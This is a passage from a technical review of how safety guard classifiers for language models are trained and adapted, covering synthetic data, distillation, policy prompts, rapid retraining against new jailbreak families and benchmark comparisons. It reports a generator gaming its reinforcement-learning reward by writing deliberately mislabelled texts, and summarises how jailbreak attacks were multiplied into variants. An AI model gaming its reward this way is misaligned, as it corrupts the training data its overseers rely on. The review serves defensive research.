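| Self-revision | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The fall from 0.85 to 0.58 suggests that many of the first drafts had the wrong label or were too confusing to learn from. This is strong evidence that borderline examples need checking, but weaker evidence that the check should be a debate, because the comparison leaves out the simpler option of having GPT-5-mini classify each finished text and discarding any that don't match the intended label. The ablation also covers only one test set of each kind, and the paper doesn't name the task or the trained model.

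The debates changed some outcomes. In more than 30% of 1,350 debates on the plan task, the judges disagreed, changed their verdicts or agreed on a label other than the intended one. In a health example, one judge first labelled an explanation of vaccine ingredients as health advice, then changed the label after an argument that it was only information. An organisation might reasonably want to make such decisions itself, but this method leaves them to the generating model unless someone reads the examples or writes a more precise policy.

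The choice of dimensions also mattered. Accuracy rose as the team used more dimension values, quickly at first and then more slowly. They kept the training set at 1,000 examples, so we can't tell from the experiments whether 200 would have been enough or 10,000 would have been better.

The synthetic test sets, whose labels a human annotator checked, were easier than the human-labelled ones on two tasks. The 3B guard scored 0.95 on synthetic privacy examples and 0.80 on human-labelled ones, and 0.95 and 0.79 on the corresponding health sets. Training on similar texts can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 0.97 and 0.82 on the two privacy sets. The generated cases were apparently clearer, even though the prompt asked for borderline ones. A team that tested only on generated text would have overestimated its guard by about 15 points on these tasks. BARRED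 needed no human labels for training, but its evaluation used 1,112 test examples that people had labelled or checked.

### HarmAug: adding synthetic requests to a labelled dataset

Synthetic text can also supplement an existing dataset. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) trained a 435-million-parameter DeBERTa classifier to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, a method called distillation. They started with WildGuardMix's labelled training set, so their seed was large.

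A 2-billion-parameter language model wrote 100,000 harmful requests. Two other models wrote a refusal and a harmful reply to each one. The teacher then labelled each request alone and with each of the two replies, which made 300,000 synthetic items.

For each training item, let p be the teacher's probabilities for harmful and harmless, q the student's, and c the label in the dataset. The student minimises

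(1 − λ) × KL(p‖q) − λ log q(c), with λ = 0.5.

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Lee and colleagues got the best results by rounding the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1, in which case the first term becomes −log q(t), where t is the teacher's label. On synthetic items, c and t are the same, so the student simply learns the teacher's verdict. On WildGuardMix items they can differ. If the teacher's label is "harmful" and the dataset's is "harmless", the loss is

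−½ log q(harmful) − ½ log q(harmless),

which is lowest when the student gives each label a probability of one half. The original labels therefore limit the teacher's influence, but only on the original texts.

The table gives F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), averaged over four test sets and three training runs:

| | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.708 | 0.772 |
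| Student, no added data | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, random word changes | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, HarmAug | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The student beat its teacher even without the synthetic requests, probably because it had also learned from WildGuardMix's labels. On average, the synthetic requests added four points of AUPRC but less than one point of F1. Almost all of the AUPRC gain came from the two less familiar test sets, OpenAI Moderation (9 points) and ToxicChat (7 points). AUPRC hardly changed on HarmBench and fell slightly on WildGuardMix.

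A much simpler method, which randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words in the existing texts, achieved half of that gain but lowered F1. When Lee and colleagues used five other language models to write the requests, AUPRC was between 0.812 and 0.822, and one of the five did slightly worse than the random word changes. The smallest generator gave the best result, so a larger one would not necessarily help.

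### Rewarding a generator for examples the guard gets wrong

A generator can also be trained on the examples a guard handles poorly, so that it writes more like them. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter guard on WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and SALAD-Bench, then calculated its loss on each training example. They set aside the 20% with the highest loss, which were the most likely to be mislabelled, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on the remaining examples with above-average loss. They then trained the guard on 10,000 new examples from the generator.

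In a second version, the team tuned the generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward for a text x, written to fit the label y, was the guard's loss on it:

r = −log q(y | x).

The method compares each reward with the others in the same batch and makes texts with above-average rewards more likely. A further term keeps the generator close to its previous version. These are the guard's scores on ToxicChat:

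| Source of the 10,000 new examples | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Reinforcement learning did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and the second round clearly made results worse. Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found that the generator had exploited the reward by writing unsafe texts when prompted for safe ones, and safe texts when prompted for unsafe ones.

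This happens because the formula gives an obviously harmful text with the wrong label a far higher reward than a slightly difficult text with the right one. If the guard correctly gives a text a 95% probability of being harmful, the reward is −log 0.95 = 0.05 when the intended label is "harmful" and −log 0.05 = 3.0 when it is "safe". A separate check on the labels, such as BARRED's debate, would target this problem, but the experiment didn't include one.

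Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator was more useful. On ToxicChat, the guard's ranking improved while F1 fell, so a new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. On the other three test sets, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points.

### The claim that synthetic data beats real data

The strongest claims for synthetic training data come from Dynamo AI. *GuardFormer*, a 2024 workshop paper from the company, states in its abstract that models trained on its synthetic data consistently beat those trained on real data. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes a milder version of the claim. The authors work for Dynamo AI and are testing guards they designed, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

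They compared three kinds of guard. TaskGuard is a classifier trained for one task on at most 5,000 examples. MultiTaskGuard first trains on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, then on a smaller set for the task. UniGuard combines the weights of several such models and picks the combination that scores best on a validation set. The table gives average F1 on public test sets for two underlying models:

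| | Synthetic task data | Real task data |
|---|---|---|
| TaskGuard, Multilingual E5 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| MultiTaskGuard, Multilingual E5 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| UniGuard, Multilingual E5 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| TaskGuard, RoBERTa-large | 57.9 | 56.5 |
| MultiTaskGuard, RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| UniGuard, RoBERTa-large | 68.9 | 63.7 |

Only TaskGuard provides a clean comparison between real and synthetic data, because the "real" versions of the other two had already trained on the million synthetic examples. TaskGuard did better when trained on real data with Multilingual E5, and on synthetic data with RoBERTa-large.

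The Multilingual E5 half of the table also includes a test that the RoBERTa half omits, the OpenAI Moderation set, on which TaskGuard scored 86.7 with real data and 70.2 with synthetic data. Without that set, TaskGuard on Multilingual E5 averages 84.0 with synthetic data and 83.8 with real data. These results suggest that the synthetic data was about as good as the real data on most of these tests and much worse on one. The synthetic data also depended on real examples, because the team put unsafe texts from the public training sets into the generator's prompts.

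The high MultiTaskGuard scores need independent confirmation. On ToxicChat, the model reached an F1 of 97 with Multilingual E5 but only 57 with RoBERTa-large. The paper describes a training input that ends with a generated rationale, and the example rationale begins by calling the prompt unsafe. The paper then refers to the same format for test inputs. If the test inputs included rationales, the model could have used them to predict the label.

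### IBM's contrastive pairs

*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Padhi and colleagues, 2025), an IBM-led paper from the AIES conference on AI and ethics, used synthetic data more narrowly. The team had first trained a 110-million-parameter detector of social bias on four human-curated datasets, but it often flagged replies that mentioned a stereotype in order to reject it, such as "It is not accurate to say that…".

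The team used the language model Mixtral to list about 50 biases, then to write pairs of statements about each, one biased and one unbiased. The unbiased statement often mentioned the same stereotype and corrected it. These contrastive pairs, like Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, make it harder for a classifier to rely on the topic alone.

The test set contained 5,198 examples of hate speech, each with a rebuttal:

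| Training data or model | Rebuttals flagged | Hate speech missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-curated | 82.4% | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| About 1,000 synthetic | 43.3% | 9.4% | 26.3% |
| Full synthetic set | 36.6% | 4.1% | 20.4% |
| Human-curated plus about 1,000 synthetic | 70.6% | 4.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama Guard, 7B | 9.3% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 1.8% | 16.6% | 9.2% |

The synthetic examples more than halved the share of rebuttals that the detector flagged. However, the test favours the synthetic examples, because its pairs of attack and rebuttal closely resemble the generated pairs. The human-curated data might do better on other kinds of bias. Even the best detector trained on synthetic examples flagged more than a third of the rebuttals, far more than either Llama Guard model did.

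Mixing the two sources worked badly. The 1,000 synthetic examples did better alone than with the human-curated data, probably because the much larger set outweighed them. Nagireddy and colleagues also ran the two detectors in sequence and flagged a text only if both did. This reduced false alarms to 32.7% but raised the miss rate to 8.3%, so the average error was no better than with the full synthetic set alone. (The paper prints 19.8%, but its own two rates average 20.5%.)

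### How much of the teacher's error the guard inherits

A test can measure inherited error only if the teacher had no part in labelling it. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 existing prompts for training, which took 7.9 hours on one small graphics card. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels adapted from the public sources. Because the team didn't generate new prompts, the experiment mostly isolates the effect of the teacher's labels.

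| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, student | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, student | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The student models performed nearly as well as the teacher overall and, like it, missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. DistilBERT caught more of the harmful prompts but also flagged twice as many harmless ones.

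Results for individual categories give better evidence of inheritance. On hate and defamation, the 8B teacher reached an F1 of only 0.51, and the three strongest students scored between 0.46 and 0.48. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which was not the main teacher, reached 0.63. Since a small model can do better on this category, the teacher's labels are a likely cause of the students' low scores. Low scores are weaker evidence when every model does badly, because the category itself may be difficult or poorly defined. Cruz Filho and colleagues interpret the low scores for harmful advice and non-violent crime this way.

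The team also found two kinds of error in the labels. The teacher often failed to flag synthetic texts full of personal information, and it marked about 240 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as safe. Correcting or removing these examples made no clear difference to the scores. That test used one training run of a very small network, and the corrections affected only about 2,000 of 75,000 training prompts, so it gives little evidence of how more widespread errors would affect the scores.

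A teacher can also correct labelling mistakes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), distillation filtered out noisy labels and raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Whether a teacher helps therefore depends partly on how good the original labels were. With a few hundred human-labelled examples for each important category, a developer could check how well the teacher follows the policy before using it to label 100,000 texts.

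### When more synthetic text stops helping

Nagireddy and colleagues generated nearly two million statements, in pairs. Removing duplicates cut the total by roughly 85%, to just over 300,000. Adding more of the remaining examples had diminishing returns. Training on the first 1,000 or so gave an average error 17 points lower than training on the human-curated data, while increasing the number to about 190,000 lowered the error by only 6 more points.

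In HarmAug, Lee and colleagues also saw smaller and smaller gains in AUPRC as they increased the number of synthetic requests from 20,000 to 100,000. They suggest redundancy as a cause, even though the added requests had increased the number of distinct clusters in the training data from 65 to 332.

In Ilin and colleagues' experiments, performance on real chatbot prompts went down. They expanded queries from ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and human testers into as many as a million synthetic ones, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe queries:

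| Synthetic examples added | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPRC | HarmBench F1 | WildGuardTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 synthetic examples raised the score substantially, but the next 900,000 reversed part of the gain. HarmBench scores showed the opposite pattern and ended higher, but HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a guard can raise its score there by flagging more of all prompts. WildGuardTest scores dropped at 100,000 examples but also ended higher. The best amount of synthetic data therefore depends on the traffic the guard will face, and developers need labelled examples of that traffic to find the right amount.

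Studies outside guardrails have found similar limits to synthetic data. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of text classification in several languages, synthetic and human-labelled examples worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, performance kept rising with human-labelled data but began to level off with synthetic data. The synthetic texts were generated without any step to encourage variety, which may have made performance level off sooner.

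Synthetic data can still be better value. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic data for training chatbots. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and one model got worse at the highest spending level. But human data never did better for the same money, because each budget bought so few human examples.

Selecting synthetic examples carefully might extend the benefit. Ilin and colleagues kept only the examples generated from ToxicChat whose internal representations were close to those of real validation examples. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.79, with less training data. The filter needs some labelled real examples because it compares each synthetic text with real texts of the same class. If the validation examples came from ToxicChat's test half, the filter used test data, and the improvement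 on new traffic would probably be smaller.

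## Adapting an existing guard to a new policy or a new kind of attack

Mazza and Levi generated a new training set for every policy because they started from general-purpose models. An operator can instead start from a guard that already recognises common harms and adjust it with a few labels, a few examples in its input or only a written policy. In one test, this cut the number of new labels to about a fifth. In another, one example of each new kind of jailbreak was enough, once a larger model had expanded it into as many as a thousand variants. But some guards keep applying the categories they learned in safety training even after the operator has given them different ones.

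A classifier learns from labels what form its answer should take, what harmful content looks like and which content a particular policy prohibits. A general language model has learned something about harm from pretraining but may have to learn the rest from the new labels. An existing guard mostly has to learn what the new policy prohibits, so it should need fewer labels, provided the policy depends on differences the guard can already detect.

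### Llama Guard's learning curve on ToxicChat

Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, so comparing the two models shows the effect of its safety training. Meta fine-tuned both on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. With 20% of the data, Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it, and with equal amounts of data Llama Guard could do better. The *Llama Guard* paper plots the results without listing the score at each point.

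If the team used the standard training half of 5,083 prompts, 20% is about 1,000 prompts, of which roughly 70 are toxic. Starting from Llama Guard therefore saved about 4,000 labels. But Llama Guard had already been trained on about 10,500 prompt-reply pairs that Meta's red team had labelled. An operator who downloads the finished guard gets the saving, but a team that built the same guard only to use it on ToxicChat would have needed more labels in total.

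Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626. A random ranking would score about 0.07, the share of toxic prompts. Llama 2 didn't answer in the required format, so the team set its score to zero. The zero is therefore little evidence of whether Llama 2 could recognise toxic text, and some of its first labelled examples probably served to teach it to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The team might have found a higher starting score by comparing the probabilities of those two words, as Mozes and colleagues did with "yes" and "no".

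The team also adapted Llama Guard without further training by changing the policy in its input. On the OpenAI Moderation set, AUPRC was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category, at most a few dozen in total, raised AUPRC to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's classifier. The examples helped more than the new category descriptions, but the differences are small and the paper gives no error margins.

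### Retraining after one example of each attack

A new kind of jailbreak leaves the policy unchanged but puts harmful requests in a form that the guard doesn't recognise. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that no guard will stop every such attack, so they propose that developers watch for successful ones and retrain the guard as soon as they find one.

The benchmark covers six families of jailbreak. For each family, one test set applies the observed attack to 100 new harmful requests, and another uses an unseen variant of the attack. The guard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, protected three chatbots in turn: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

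In the most important step, which the team calls proliferation, Llama 3.1 70B received an observed attack and wrote new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per family. The team then fine-tuned the guard on the observed attacks, the variants and ordinary user messages. With one observed example per family, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the familiar type and by 93.6% for the altered versions, averaged over the chatbots. These reductions are relative, so if half of all attacks had succeeded before, 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards.

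The variants account for much of this. In one experiment, the team repeated the observed attacks until the training set was as large as the one with variants. About 12% of attacks then succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at generating variants. Because the two training sets were the same size, extra training steps can't explain the difference, though they might in the experiments with T5 XXL's soft prompts. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, but the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

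Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with four other defences built from the same examples. One used text patterns written by a language model. After one example, these patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions. Another defence, which put the five most similar attacks into the guard's input, held up better than the patterns on altered versions. Fine-tuning gave the largest reductions on both familiar and altered attacks.

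On WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, all five defences made the system refuse more harmless messages, but fine-tuning caused only a small increase. This test was fairly easy because the team had set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before, the guard had trained on other WildChat messages, and filters had already removed inappropriate content. Testing on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would better show whether the guard had learned to detect harm or only the style of the attacks.

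The count of six labels (one per family) excludes the machine-written variants, the harmless messages and what Llama Guard 2 had already learned. It also excludes the work of noticing the first successful attack, which is already identified in the benchmark. Peng and colleagues point out that their approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because developers then have time to react. It is a poor fit where a single reply could do serious damage. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show what would happen if attackers studied the retrained guard and changed their methods again.

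### Examples in the input

Retraining a guard takes time and can make it worse at what it already does well. If the guard instead reads examples along with each item it checks, an operator can add or remove examples immediately. But a long list of policies and examples may not fit into the input, and irrelevant ones can mislead the guard.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, adapt a guard by looking up one relevant past case, a precedent, for each new image. Their guard is based on LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. For every labelled image, the model generates a caption, a verdict under the policy and an explanation. If the verdict matches the label, the case goes into a database. If not, the model critiques and rewrites the caption, then tries again. The team also fine-tunes the model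 on the revised captions and the labels. In use, the system finds a similar image in the database and adds that case's policy and explanation to the input.

To test adaptation, the team treated each of 11 categories of unsafe image as new in turn. The guards had 160 labelled images for each of the other ten categories and 16 for the new one. LlavaGuard, the main comparison, fine-tunes the same LLaVA model on a fixed list of policies. The other two methods train small classifiers or prompts on CLIP, an older image model. The table shows average results on the new category:

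| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded (CLIP) | 0.602 | 0.435 | 0.505 |
| Q16 (CLIP) | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.784 | 0.359 | 0.492 |
| Precedents | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.659 |

LlavaGuard was usually right when it flagged an image, but it missed almost two-thirds of the violations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the policies it was trained on, which makes it less likely to flag anything else. A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed images. Each run also used a total of 1,616 labelled images, so the result is about adding a category to an existing guard with few new examples, and it doesn't show that 16 images are enough to build a guard.

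Precedents also helped models that the team did not train. With 16 images per category, they raised GPT-4o's F1 across all 11 categories from 0.584 to 0.726. The lower score comes from a prompt with all the policy definitions, so the gain reflects both having labelled cases and finding the right one. The length of the policy list was part of the problem, since applying 11 policies instead of one lowered GPT-4o's F1 by 0.128 with the definitions and by 0.045 with precedents.

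*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts an image guard to a new category with written examples based on the category's definition, so nobody has to collect harmful pictures. The version with 8 billion parameters improved with more detailed examples and with up to four of them, but got worse with more than four. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long list draws the model's attention away from the general definition. The version with 2 billion parameters did poorly with every number and format of examples, because it tended to keep using the categories it had been trained on.

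With four written examples, the 8-billion-parameter version performed about as well as GPT-4o on eight new categories and far better than two other specialised guards. Some of these categories, such as guns, cocaine and fire, were not very new, because the guard's training set already had categories for weapons and substance abuse and for disasters and emergencies. Gambling and cults are better tests of adaptation.

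### How large a model needs to be to learn from its input

Results from the two SafeVision models suggest that how well a model learns from examples in its input depends on its size. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) measured this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These are general models not trained as guards, so the results show what prompting can do by itself.

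The team took about 15,900 posts from mental health datasets and had GPT-3.5 write a safe, a borderline and an unsafe version of each. One task was to tell the three apart. Another was to name the type of harm, using categories from Llama Guard. The team also fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The table gives accuracy, with the results for type of harm averaged over three common categories:

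| | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, borderline or unsafe, no examples | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Safe, borderline or unsafe, nine examples | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Type of harm, no examples | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Type of harm, two to four examples per category | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Type of harm, fine-tuned | 0.86 | – | – | – |

On the three-way task, nine examples raised even the smallest model's accuracy by 31 points. "Borderline" is an unusual class, and the examples probably showed the models what it meant. Naming the type of harm was much harder for the smallest model. With examples, it scored 100% on suicide and self-harm and 0% on the other two categories, the same scores it would get by always answering "self-harm".

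After fine-tuning, the same model slightly outscored the prompted 70-billion-parameter model on average, 0.86 to 0.84. The small model was more accurate on violence (0.99 against 0.86) and controlled substances (0.78 against 0.71), but less accurate on suicide and self-harm (0.81 against 0.96). That could be reason enough to prefer the large model in a mental health application.

The fine-tuning data came from a pool of about 31,700 safe and unsafe texts, while the prompted models were given a handful of examples, so this result also isn't about scarce labels. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test texts, and generated tests can be too easy, as BARRED's were on two tasks.

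### Guards that read a written policy

An operator who can't supply any examples can still describe what to block, but this only works if the guard uses the description and not only the labels it was trained on earlier. Llama Guard's developers trained for this by altering the category list in the training inputs. They sometimes removed categories that a text did not violate, and sometimes removed every category it did violate and changed its label to "safe". The same text could then be safe or unsafe depending on the list, so the model could not reliably predict the label from the text alone.

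OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a complete policy written by the developer. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested its 20-billion-parameter version alongside a system of the same name as the paper, which needs no training. The CourtGuard system searches the policy documents for relevant passages. One copy of a language model then argues that a reply is dangerous and another defends it, normally for two rounds. A third copy gives the reply two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the rules and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe and 4 as borderline.

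These are average scores over eight safety test sets:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss, 20B, one simple prompt | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss, 20B | 0.87 | 0.86 |

CourtGuard scored only slightly higher than WildGuard, a much smaller guard that needs a single pass. CourtGuard's two rounds of debate and a judgment take five calls to a model with 20 or 70 billion parameters, which is a lot for a check on every message. OpenAI's guard did no better than the general model of the same size with a simple prompt, and its F1 on ToxicChat was only 0.32. These results don't show that it follows policies badly, because the test labels reflect the dataset makers' policies.

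Changing the policy is a more relevant test. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety documents with rules on Wikipedia vandalism, and the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without new labels. The 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The pretraining data of large language models probably also includes a good deal about Wikipedia's rules, so a company's private policy could be harder to apply.

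### A 0.6-billion-parameter guard in new settings

Small guards have more trouble when both the policy and the kind of input are new. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *UNIGUARD*, which is unrelated to Dynamo AI's UniGuard. They started with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 1,000 labelled cases from four public datasets, holding back 100 to choose settings. A language model rewrote the cases as conversations and as records of AI agents using tools, which made 8,482 texts in total. None of these texts came with a written policy of the kind used in the tests.

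Besides learning the labels, the guard learned to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways. Let z_i be the guard's summary vector for text i, scaled to length 1, and let P(i) be the other texts in the batch that have the same case and label. Training minimises

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ exp(z_i·z_a/τ)],

where the outer sum runs over the texts p in P(i), the inner sum runs over all the texts a that i is compared with, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when versions of one case move closer together and other cases move further away. Another loss term penalises the guard for being more confident about one version than its results on the others justify.

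The table shows F1 on three benchmarks. ATBench contains records of agents' actions. PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations and other interactions with a written policy.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the labels only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Full method | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
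| Full method, with policy examples added | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The full method added between 9 and 20 points. Ordinary training on the rewritten cases produced about half of that gain on DynaBench and more than half on the other two benchmarks. On ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average, so the guard kept nearly all of its earlier performance.

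The original guard's very low scores mean it flagged almost none of the violations in agent records, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more often. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half unsafe, and Pham and colleagues' main results don't include false positive rates. The 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench is therefore weak evidence that the guard applies the policy it is given. PolicyGuard 4B, which was trained on policy violations in agent records, scored much higher on PolicyGuardBench but failed on ATBench.

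Averaged over the three benchmarks, the typical gap between the new guard's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 43 points to 8, so an operator can use that confidence to send uncertain cases to a person. With a cut-off chosen on the held-back cases, the guard decided 73% to 78% of the test items by itself, compared with 34% to 42% without the extra loss term.

### When a written policy can replace labels

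Including a policy in the input helps most when the model already recognises what the policy describes and has not learned a conflicting rule. The 8-billion-parameter model that Alderete and colleagues prompted met both conditions on ordinary safety tests, and it beat their trained guards on jailbreaks. Sreedhar and colleagues' label-only guard had already learned rules that conflict with some of the written policies in CoSApien, and training did not improve its performance there.

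*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a guard uses its policy by showing it the same image under different rules. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity in an educational picture that a family policy blocks. The benchmark has 2,000 combinations of 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies but not others. Besides F1, the paper reports a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model handles such a change correctly.

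They also trained guards with 3 and 7 billion parameters on images paired with varying policies. For an image that a policy q⁺ blocks and a policy q⁻ allows, one part of the loss is

max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]),

where s is the guard's score for "unsafe" and m is a fixed margin. This part reaches zero only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. Since the image is the same both times, the guard can't achieve this by recognising a suspicious object.

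The first and third columns below use policies from the families in the new guards' training data. The other two use policies held out from that data.

| | F1, trained families | F1, held-out policies | Shift score, trained families | Shift score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 61.5 | 54.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
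| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The existing guards seldom changed their verdict correctly when the policy changed. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 was no higher than it would have been if the guard had blocked every image, which scores fairly well because the labels are split about evenly. Even a carefully written policy can't replace labels for a guard like this.

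Training Qwen2.5-VL 7B on varied policies to produce PolicyShiftGuard 7B raised its F1 on held-out policies from 12.1 to 67.0. PolicyShiftGuard 7B still scored about 20 points lower on held-out policies than on policies from familiar families, and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 38 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more general model with no training on this task, had a higher F1 on held-out policies than PolicyShiftGuard 7B. A small guard may therefore still need labels for a policy that differs from those it was trained on.

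Song and colleagues found a way to make such labels without having anyone judge each image under each policy. Three image models recorded facts about every picture, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled the few disagreements. A short program then applied each policy's rule to those facts. In blind checks, people's judgments matched the resulting labels 88% to 90% of the time. When a rule changes, the program can relabel the whole collection at once, unless the new rule depends on something the models didn't record.

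## What much larger training sets add

The guards that operators adapt to a new policy were usually trained on far more labelled examples than the operators could collect. Qwen3Guard, the starting point for UNIGUARD, was trained on 1.19 million examples, over a hundred times as many as Google's ShieldGemma. Guards trained at that scale do better on long replies, on the written reasoning of newer models and probably across languages. But on ordinary English requests they score only slightly higher than a guard trained on about 87,000 examples, and they can still miss most harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style.

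### Four guard families on one test

The training sets of four widely used guard families cover most of the range:

| | Parameters | Training examples | Data and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 billion | 10,500 | Google's own data and Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86,759 | Mostly synthetic texts, largely GPT-4 labels |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | 1.19 million | Human labels and votes by Qwen models |
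| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 2.8 million | Labels by one large model, checked by another |

*TRACE* tests all four on the same 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, together with replies and reasoning traces from four chat models. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards its answer, and it can contain dangerous details even when the final reply is a refusal. Three large language models voted on each label, and people intervened only when no model in the majority had quoted a genuine passage as evidence.

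The scores are F1. The last row is the calculated F1 of a classifier that flags everything.

| | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
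| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

ShieldGemma did worse than flagging everything, but this is weak evidence of what 10,500 examples can achieve. Google trained it to detect four kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment), while TRACE has nine categories, including breaches of data privacy and reckless financial advice.

WildGuard is a better reference point. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was trained on 14 times as many examples as WildGuard and scored 2 points higher on prompts. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 32 times as many and also scored 2 points higher. These leads are barely measurable, because with about 2,000 prompts each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points.

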